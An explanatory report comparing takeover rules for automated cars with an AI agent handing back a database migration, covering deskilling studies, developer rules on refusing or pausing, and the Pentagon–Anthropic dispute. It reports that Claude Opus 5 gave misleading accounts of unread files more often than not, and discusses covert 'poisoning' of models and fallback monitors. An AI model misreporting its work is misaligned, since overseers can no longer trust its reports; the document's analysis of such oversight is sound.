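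These rules date from a revision that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), which tracks changes to the regulation, lists four later supplements, and none of its summaries mentions a change to hand-back timing. In May 2026, Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency still gave Regulation 157 as the approval standard for such cars.

A UN forum adopted the text of a broader regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary of the new rules, distinguishes systems that need a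 person to fall back on from those that don't. With the first kind, the car must check that the person is ready before it hands over control, and must bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds.

### How long drivers take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied hand-backs with no emergency, such as a planned exit from a motorway. In a simulator, 26 people either read a newspaper or monitored the system while the car drove itself. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the simulated speed was 70 mph, and people needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. People took longer when they had been reading than when they had been monitoring the system, and their times varied more.

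At that speed, a car following Regulation 157 could stop about 18 seconds after the demand began, before the slowest person in the experiment responded. She might well have responded sooner if an alarm had been getting louder. But Eriksson and Stanton's main point, that designing for the average driver fails slow drivers, still holds. They also warn that a short lead time, such as seven seconds, can make people swerve or brake harshly when nothing on the road requires it.

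*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of this research. It covers 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

People generally take longer when they have more time, and that outlier is an extreme case. Zhang and colleagues quote figures for the four most common warning times from Eriksson and Stanton's review of earlier studies. The last column is the difference between the first two.

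| Warning before the limit | Average takeover time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

The rows come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but drivers seem to have used only part of any extra time for the takeover. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when nothing is urgent, people check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking over. A slow takeover is therefore not necessarily bad, and they advise against making speed a design target.

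Drivers also took over about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, either because it came on a schedule or because they could infer it from the traffic, though only a handful of studies tested this. They were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first. Many experiments deliberately make the request unpredictable. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulator study at Delft, issued each request at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds into automated driving so that drivers could not anticipate it. Results from such experiments apply to partners whose withdrawal is announced but unpredictable, and people who know their exit is two minutes away may do better.

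*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a more recent systematic review, finds no consensus on a takeover time that would suit every situation. It cites 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from Zhang and colleagues.

Designers cannot use these averages to determine how much warning is safe. As Zhang and colleagues point out, crashes depend on the rare, very slow response, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep. The averages also exclude people who never responded, for whom the minimum-risk manoeuvre exists. Only 5 of the 129 experiments used a real car, so participants in the others had no real crash to fear.

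### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Takeover time usually ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. Some of the experiments counted a two-degree turn of the steering wheel as steering, which a driver can do without knowing whether there is a car in the next lane.

What a driver was doing before a takeover affects her hands and her understanding differently. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time. Looking at something without holding it added 0.29 seconds, and mentally demanding tasks and listening tasks made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms back to the wheel took longer than perceiving and processing the warning. These times alone don't show that a driver can safely do mental arithmetic as long as her hands are free.

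But their analysis measured only how fast people took over, not how well. In several of the experiments they cite, drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. Liu and colleagues, summarising other research, likewise say that demanding tasks disrupt how drivers redirect their gaze and make the takeover worse.

In the simulator study *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers' Takeover*, between 17.9 and 25.6 per cent of participants took control before looking back at the road when a takeover request interrupted another task. For a moment, neither the driver nor the car was monitoring the road. Fewer than 2.6 per cent did this when the system had first told them to start monitoring. The earlier message also gave them more time, so the experiment can't show whether two stages are better than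 one long warning. Drivers also need to look at the road to understand it, but looking doesn't guarantee that they do.

An office agent could use the same two stages. It could first tell the administrator, "I may not be able to convert the payment table; please look at the log," and then hand the table back only after she has opened it. If it sends a single message saying the table is now hers, she may start typing commands before she knows which database the invoices are in.

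### When the warning comes too late

The ten seconds in Regulation 157 help only if the car detects that it is reaching its limit. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars in situations where their steering systems could no longer keep them in lane. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds. A driver who waited for the request and then took the average 2.72 seconds to touch the controls would by then have been out of her lane for more than two seconds.

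Such a warning technically hands back control, but it comes too late to count as notice. She is protected only if she has been watching all along, as a Level 2 driver must.

A car may also give no warning, leaving the driver to notice the obstacle or missing lane marking. In the experiments Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers took over about 0.58 seconds faster when the car requested it than when only the event prompted them. This probably understates how much a warning helps. Participants knew they were in an experiment and had an event in front of them that could prompt them, and the average excluded anyone who failed to react. The tests are also too short for people to grow bored or complacent, and drivers take over less well from systems they trust more, according to research cited by Visual Expert, a consultant's site. If so, the warning matters most after months of uneventful driving,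 which almost nobody has simulated.

### Carmakers retreat from Level 3

Level 3 cars, which have the most carefully specified hand-back, are becoming harder to buy, at least from European makers. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade publication Autohaus, reports that Mercedes and BMW are leaving Level 3 for now, while driver assistance takes on more tasks and robotaxis advance. *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that BMW plans to stop offering its Level 3 system in the 7 Series, and that Stellantis has shelved one that it had called ready for deployment in February 2025.

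The reasons it gives are mostly commercial. The systems work on few roads and cost a lot, and drivers don't use them enough. While a Level 3 system is driving, part of the responsibility also passes from the driver to the car, so the maker has to spend more on testing and accept more legal risk.

Mercedes is instead bringing out a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h on motorways. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, reports that it will arrive in Germany at the end of 2026 and that, according to Mercedes, drivers must always be ready to take over. The driver has less to do than before but must still notice when the system can't handle a situation.

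Suppliers of office agents face a similar choice. A supplier that promises timely notice has to find out where its agent will fail and take responsibility for the cases it misses. Telling customers to check everything costs the supplier less, but customers may still leave the agent running overnight. An administrator who does this has accepted Level 2 terms but is using the agent as a Level 3 service.

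### A minimum-risk manoeuvre for office work

Two parts of the driving rules carry over to other shared tasks. Notice has to be long enough for the person to recover, and there has to be a safe state that the machine can reach if she never answers. For the migration, the rules might translate like this:

| In the car | In the migration |
|---|---|
| The car monitors whether the driver is available | Before redirecting invoicing, the agent gets the administrator to confirm that she can be reached |
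| For a planned exit, the demand comes early enough for the car to stop without her | The agent reports a table it can't convert while it can still leave the company with a working system |
| The car keeps driving during the demand | The agent continues with harmless work and starts nothing irreversible |
| The warning escalates within four seconds | A message becomes a phone call, then a call to a colleague |
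| The car stops in the safest place it can reach | The agent returns every program to one complete, up-to-date database |
| The hazard lights stay on and the car won't restart by itself | Staff see which database to use, and the agent waits for someone to restart it |

The fifth row is the hardest to carry out. A car can usually make itself safer by slowing down, but an agent that stops partway through the migration leaves the work split between two databases. The company has to create the safe state beforehand, for example by copying every new invoice back to the old database until the migration is complete. It could also adapt the rule about speeds above 60 km/h and forbid the agent to redirect a program unless the agent has shown that it can redirect it back without losing data.

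The time needed is also of a different order. A driver takes seconds to get her hands on the wheel and can see most of what she needs through the windscreen. An administrator has to see the message, work out what state the databases are in, and then do the work. Suppose messages can wait six hours before she sees them, she needs four hours to establish which records have changed where, and reconciling them by hand takes twenty-four. She then needs 34 hours' notice. To have everything ready by eight on Monday morning, the message must reach her inbox by ten on Saturday evening, and even that assumes she doesn't sleep. A designer who measured only how fast administrators open the message would be repeating the mistake of equating a touch on the wheel with a safe takeover. (If she has also lost practice at migrations, all of this will take longer.)

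The figures from the experiments don't apply to an administrator working with an AI agent. Participants read newspapers or did memory exercises for short periods, and according to Visual Expert, nobody has tested deeply absorbing tasks such as writing a complex paper. An administrator may well be doing something like that when the agent hands back control.

An automated car also works within much narrower limits than an agent does. Regulation 157 confines the car to one type of road and requires the manufacturer to declare the kinds of situation in which the car will hand back control. Nobody can draw up such a list for everything an agent might find in a company's files. The company can get closer to one by narrowing the job, for instance by giving the agent only tables that someone has already checked for medical records.

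Finally, a car can stop itself only if it is still working. After a severe failure, the regulation requires only that the system aim to return control safely, because it may no longer be able to do more. Similarly, an agent can't restore anything once its supplier has switched it off, so a company could give that job to a small monitoring program on another server. The monitor would check for the progress line the agent writes every half hour. If two were missing, it would block the agent's access and switch every program back to the old database. This would work whatever the reason the agent stopped, even if its supplier went offline.

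## What happens to people's work when the AI is taken away

After the monitor switches every program back to the old database, someone still has to move the company's records. The administrator can bring in another AI or do the work by hand. The earlier calculation included the possibility that a year of relying on the agent would make her worse at migrations. Researchers have begun to test whether AI has this effect.

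When a useful AI disappears, people will get less done even if they are as capable as before, so a drop in output doesn't show that they have lost skill. To find out whether the administrator has become less able to do the work alone, one has to compare her unaided work with that of people who never had the AI, or with her own unaided work from before she had it.

### Practising with an AI and then losing it

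Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, made the first kind of comparison. They recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. In each experiment, they randomly assigned some participants to work with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a control group worked on the same problems without AI. The chatbot already had every problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared, and both groups worked on three final problems alone. Anyone could skip a problem, which the researchers treated as giving up. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes.

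The table shows how people did on the three final problems, with the AI group first and the control group second. Each effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

| Experiment | People analysed | Problems before the AI left | Answered correctly | Effect size | Skipped | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 185 / 120 | 12 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% | 0.27 |
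| 2: fractions | 308 / 277 | 11 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% | 0.10 |
| 3: reading comprehension | 85 / 83 | 5 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment probably overestimates the harm. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group could solve those problems by copying the AI's answers. The screening removed 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, so more of the weak participants stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples that disappeared when the AI did, in case losing any sidebar was distracting.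 The gap in correct answers between the groups fell from 17 points to 6. It was 7 points among people who had solved every problem in the screening test, so the remaining gap doesn't seem to come from weak participants.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems and skipped 13 per cent. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent and skipped 5 per cent, much like the control group. This suggests that copying answers harms later performance, but people chose how to use the chatbot. Those who said they had not used it solved 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the control group, although both had worked unaided. The non-users were therefore probably better at fractions or more determined from the start, and the same may be true of people who asked for hints.

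It is also possible that nobody lost any skill. The control group had practised during the session, and one of the three final fraction problems was identical to an earlier one, so someone who had worked it out was better prepared than someone who had copied the answer. The effect on the administrator is much the same, because she gets no practice from the migrations the agent does for her. But she may find it easier to make up missed practice than to recover lost ability.

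The results for giving up are harder to apply to the administrator. Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, whereas if she skips the payment table, her company can't send invoices. Liu and colleagues also tested people immediately after the AI was taken away, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) found a similar loss in a longer experiment, in which pupils practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then took an exam without it. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a chatbot that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer.

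KQED reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the textbook group, but scored 17 per cent worse in the exam. Those with the tutor version solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well in the exam as the textbook group. Bastani and colleagues suggest that pupils used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

This study is better evidence that the kind of help matters than Liu and colleagues' experiment, because the researchers decided who got which version, whereas Liu's participants chose for themselves whether to use hints. It also shows that people's work with an AI is a poor guide to how well they will do without it. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have expected both chatbot groups to beat the textbook group in the exam, and neither did. An employer who looks only at how many migrations the administrator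 and her agent complete could similarly overestimate how well she would do alone.

The tutor's method of giving hints is harder to use in a database migration. A hint can be better than an answer for a pupil, who is trying to learn, but a company uses an agent to get the database moved. An agent that only gave hints would leave the administrator with most of the work. She could instead convert some of the tables herself on each job, which takes time but keeps her in practice.

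### Experienced doctors without their AI

Endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, have years of training, unlike pupils and people doing fractions for a survey, who are still learning or out of practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines how well endoscopists worked without AI after it had become part of their routine. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

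Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* reports data from four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres started using AI to spot growths in late 2021 but still did some colonoscopies without it. In these, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it may have been quite small or very large.

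This observational study compared two periods but had no group of similar centres that went without AI during the same months, so anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed to the decline. The decline remained when the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex, but the doctors might have become busier, or their patients might have differed in other ways. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

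Even if it was, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had got used to the computer marking suspicious spots, rather than lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues write of a negative effect on "endoscopist behaviour", which allows for either explanation. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that overreliance on AI might be part of the reason. A warning might be enough to correct a careless habit, but doctors would need practice to regain a lost skill.

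Other evidence from the same field is more encouraging. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes the study as a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy. It would be premature to assume that experts generally get worse once they have an AI, or that an administrator with twenty years' experience will lose her skills as fast as someone who learned the job using an agent.

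### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off Italian users until late April. Economists could therefore compare programmers in Italy with those in neighbouring countries who still had access. Two teams did so using public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and reached different conclusions.

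Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. They found no significant overall change in output, but the chance that a user closed an issue (a bug report or a request for an improvement) on a given day fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from a typical level of 1.4 per cent.

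Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something during the first two working days, after which the increase shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's faulty code had been slowing these users down, so they may briefly have been better off without it. But the finding concerns a chatbot from early 2023, and today's agents write much better code.

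In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal during the eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. They counted new projects, changes to code and proposals to add code to a project. Italian output fell by 6.4 per cent during the ban and recovered to its earlier level once ChatGPT returned. The average Italian user made about six contributions a week, so the loss was roughly one contribution every two and a half weeks. Less experienced programmers lost the most output, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

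Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Kreitmeir and Raschky's short window, since software takes longer than four days to design, write and test. That is plausible, because someone halfway through a project might spend the first week finishing code that ChatGPT had already helped with, and get stuck only later. Kreitmeir and Raschky also mainly recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, which could hide a modest drop in activity, although they got similar results when they used full counts. The longer study is better evidence of what happens over a month without ChatGPT, though the shorter one is better for the first few days.

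Kreitmeir and Raschky found no general fall in programmers' output in those first days, but they found signs that people adjusted quickly. Italians searched more for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. An earlier version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), found that use of one route into Tor, a network that hides a user's location, had risen by the first working day after the ban. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code. Both studies therefore probably underestimate the effect of losing AI altogether.

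Neither study provides much evidence about whether relying on AI erodes skills. ChatGPT had been out for only four months when the ban began, so few programmers had time to forget how to work without it. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italians took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the ban, which suggests that ChatGPT had been helping people to learn. But people who tried a new language with an AI's help may not have been able to use it alone.

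### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government's directive of June 2026 took away two much stronger models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with as little warning. Its ban on foreign nationals covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Some customers got access back earlier than others. Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* reports that the government authorised a small group of American cybersecurity firms four days before it lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

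Only one study appears to have measured how the removal affected users' work. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during the three days between its release and the directive with 8,908 who had used Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The outcome was the share of pull requests (proposals to add code to a project) accepted within seven days.

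Most of the Fable 5 users changed models. While Fable 5 was available, 82 per cent of their pull requests named it. During the suspension, under 1 per cent did, and 75 per cent named Opus 4.8. Their acceptance rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, so there is no sign that they slowed down.

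This is good evidence that programmers could replace Fable 5 with a slightly weaker model and carry on, but weaker evidence that the replacement worked as well. More than nine in ten of their pull requests were already being accepted, so a better model could have raised the rate only slightly. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the programmer who wrote the request had also accepted it in 95 per cent of cases, so acceptance usually shows only that the writer was satisfied. Hua had no reliable comparison group for the number of requests per day, and three days was hardly long enough for anyone to build working habits around Fable 5.

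The study also leaves out the hours that would matter most to the administrator. Hua excluded pull requests from the evening of Friday 12 June to Monday 15 June, because code submitted just after the switch might have been written before it. This was sensible for comparing two models, but the study therefore doesn't cover work that was half finished when Fable 5 disappeared, such as any migration that stopped that weekend with its records split between two databases.

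Many of the programmers did not go straight back to Fable 5. In the first two weeks after access returned, only 27 per cent of their pull requests named it, or about 41 per cent of those that named any model. Some may have become wary of a model that could become unavailable again, but others may have been content with Opus 4.8 or curious about Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released at about the same time.

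The administrator has two fallbacks, her own skills and another AI, and using the other AI can hide a decline in her skills. If she switches to Opus 4.8 whenever Fable 5 is unavailable, her work may hardly suffer, and she will have no reason to notice that she can no longer do a migration by hand. She would find out only when both models were unavailable, for instance during an outage at their supplier.

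### What people knew beforehand

These studies also differ in how much warning people had.

| Study | What people lost | What they knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5, for the last three problems | It would be missing for some problems, but not which |
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4, for an exam | Presumably that they would take the exam without it |
| Budzyń and colleagues | AI detection, in some examinations | Presumably, before each examination, whether they would have it |
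| Kreitmeir and Raschky; Bonabi and colleagues | ChatGPT, for four weeks | Nothing |
| Hua | Fable 5, for 19 days | Nothing |
| Oh and colleagues | All chatbots and similar tools, for four working days | The dates, to which they had agreed |

Only the Italian ban and the June directive came without any warning. Liu and colleagues write that they removed the AI without warning, but their instructions had said that ChatGPT "won't be available" for some problems. Like an administrator who knows that her agent sometimes stops, the participants knew they would lose the AI but not when. They could have used the earlier problems to prepare, but most copied the answers. Their pay was fixed, so they had little reason to do otherwise, but the result suggests that telling people an AI will become unavailable is not enough to make them keep up their own skills.

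None of the studies warned some people and not others, so they can't show how much difference a warning makes. The last one in the table, *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), does show what people do with a warning. It asked ten heavy users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. The diaries can show how people coped, but the study had no comparison group and didn't measure output, so it can't show how much work they lost.

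Several participants coped by moving work to another time. One put tasks off until the study was over. Another said she would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Advance warning let her avoid the problem but didn't make her better at coding. An administrator who knows that the agent will be unavailable next weekend can likewise postpone the migration, but not once invoicing is already running on the new database.

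Others lowered their standards. A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails decided they didn't need to be perfect. Some participants found asking a colleague more helpful than asking a chatbot, though many had been reluctant to bother anyone. When working alone, people also understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

The controlled and medical studies found smaller losses than the earlier calculation, which assumed that the value of working alone had fallen by half. Relative to the comparison groups, scores fell by 8 to 23 per cent in Liu and colleagues' experiments and by 17 per cent in Bastani and colleagues' exam, and the endoscopists' detection rate fell by 21 per cent. But none of these studies followed people for a full year, and the value of a job needn't fall in proportion to a test score, since one badly converted table can be enough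 to stop the invoices. A decline may also be hard to see in the administrator's own choices, because a weaker fallback can lower her reliance threshold and make the agent look like a better choice.

She also may not be able to tell just by thinking about it how well she would manage without the AI. Oh and colleagues' participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI, because they hadn't realised how much it had been speeding them up. Before the next migration, the administrator could time herself converting one table without AI on a copy of the database. She would then know on Friday afternoon if the work takes her three hours rather than the one she had counted on.

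## Developers' written rules on stopping, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administrator can learn what she can do without the agent by timing herself on one table. She can judge when she may have to work without it by reading the rules its developer has published. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe in detail when their models should refuse, pause or hand back work. These rules cover only what the model does. The company that supplies the model may also switch it off, and the contract may forbid some uses even when the model works. In 2026 the US military and Anthropic fought in two courts over a mixture of the model's behavior, the supplier's ability to switch it off and the contract's limits on its use.

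### Objecting before the work starts

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In it, the company asks Claude to decline openly. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should tell users what it can't help with so they can seek help elsewhere, and it should not hand over deliberately weakened work while pretending to do its best. An agent that follows this rule and won't convert the payment table has to say so, which gives the administrator a chance to do the work herself.

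Anthropic also wants Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task, because half-finished actions can do more harm than finishing or never starting. The administrator's payoffs support this, since an objection on Friday leaves her with 4, the same as working alone, while the same objection on Sunday leaves her with −6.

The surgeon in Anthropic's comparison can usually study the patient's scans before agreeing to operate, but an agent may find the fraudulent invoices only when it opens the fortieth table. It could look through every table first, though this takes time. Suppose one job in ten contains something the agent will refuse to handle, and learning this on Friday instead of Sunday adds 10 points to the administrator's score. A search that finds every such problem then gains her an average of 1 point per job. If searching lowers her score by half a point per job, it is worthwhile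 as long as it finds more than half of these problems.

A surgeon who discovers mid-operation that the plan won't work closes the wound before she leaves. An agent could similarly return every program to the old database and then decline to go on. This wouldn't make it complicit in the fraud, since it would only restore what existed on Friday. Anthropic gives similar advice for a different case, saying that Claude may bring work to an orderly close if the work is continuing and no human seems to know about it. Extending this advice to refusals would be sensible.

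No developer could forbid agents from stopping partway, because anyone who wanted an agent's help with a fraud would then leave the fraudulent table until last, when the agent could no longer refuse. Anthropic leaves the decision to Claude's judgement, which is reasonable, but the administrator can't tell how bad a discovery has to be before the agent stops.

Anthropic asks Claude to limit the time it spends waiting for a human during long unattended jobs, for example by sending a question and doing other work in the meantime, or by making choices that are easy to undo. A pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

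### A scope with an expiry date

Under OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, a model may refuse all or part of a request but should not secretly hold back effort on work it has accepted. In September 2025, OpenAI added a rule that an agent on a long task should agree on a scope with the user. The scope covers the subgoals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user will accept, and when the agent must pause for approval. It must also include a time or condition at which the agent stops unless someone renews the scope.

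This is much like the expiring commitment that the administrator and her agent might agree to on Friday. It also comes closer to what Gilbert requires than a published list of stopping conditions does, because the user has accepted the terms, not just had the chance to read them.

But an expiry date can cause the harm she wants to avoid. If the scope expires at two on Sunday morning, an obedient agent will stop with the records split between two databases. She should therefore also specify what state the agent must leave the system in, and forbid it to redirect a program unless it has time to finish or undo the change.

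### Ended chats and retired models

In August 2025, Anthropic let two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end conversations in its consumer chat applications. The company described this as a last resort for persistently harmful or abusive exchanges that Claude has repeatedly tried to redirect. Claude may also end a chat if the user asks. It should not end one when someone may be in immediate danger of hurting themselves or others. The user can't add to an ended conversation but can start a new one immediately, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

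This is a mild form of withdrawal, because the user keeps the text and can resume within seconds. It also seems rare, since Anthropic's models typically left only about 2 per cent of the time even when researchers sent them mostly harmful requests. An agent that could leave a database migration this way would need stricter rules, because editing a message can't restore two databases to an earlier state.

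Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which is enough time to finish any job under way and test a replacement. The promise covers only retirements that Anthropic plans itself, so it didn't apply when a government directive removed Fable 5 in a single evening. Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights of its released models (the numbers that make up each one) for as long as the company exists, but this doesn't entitle customers to keep using a retired model.

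How much notice customers get can also depend on which product they use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, although software developers could still use it through OpenAI's API. After complaints, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT for paying users.

### What a published rule lets a user predict

From these documents, the administrator can predict fairly confidently that an agent built on Claude will refuse anything on Anthropic's short list of absolute prohibitions. She can also expect the agent to prefer asking before an irreversible step. She can't tell how often it will stop, because the documents describe what the developers intend, not how the models behave. Anthropic acknowledges that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not fit the description. For example, the company asks Claude to be honest about what it has and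 hasn't done, yet when Claude Opus 5 had left files unread, it gave a misleading report more often than not.

She also has to check that the document covers her model. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and models for special purposes may differ. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this difference affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, in 2025. The CDC was using Anthropic's commercial model instead of a version tailored to government, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and other companies to correct the problem. Government lawyers later cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

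### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used the Claude Gov models since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

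In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

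On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, but he required it to keep serving the department for up to six months.

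The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two different laws. They were based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it believed someone had crossed one of its red lines. His reasons included the two limits and Anthropic's criticism of the department in the press.

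In one incident he cited, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, although Michael considered that use clearly permitted. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site article, links the episode to the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

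Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call for permission whenever it wanted an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since otherwise there would have been no exceptions at all, but an officer in the middle of an operation would still have to wait for the company to answer the phone.

### No switch in a classified system

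Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing what Michael feared. Once it hands the model to the department or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before they let it replace the old one. Claude Gov's monitor does record risk scores for prompts, but it can't intervene, and Anthropic can't read the scores.

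The government offered no evidence against this and changed its argument. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the department's use of Claude before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that the department feared Anthropic might "poison" a future model by secretly building its own moral judgments into it, and that real-time access was not the true concern.

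This argument is better than the one it replaced. Anthropic does decide how each new Claude behaves, and nobody can determine a model's dispositions from its weights with any certainty. But the argument applies equally to every company that trains models.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California court on almost every claim. She set aside one of the two designations and Hegseth's order to contractors. The law behind that designation defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a sensitive system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert acts and hacking. She reasoned that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term, however stubbornly, is doing something quite different.

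She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. A hearing could have cleared up what she called a core misunderstanding about how the technology works. The law required the department to consider less intrusive measures, and she found no sign that it had. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, not from the official negotiating the contract.

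Lin thought the government's conduct showed that it did not really fear sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security, and on 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" on the contract. Agencies later discussed using Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model, for sensitive work.

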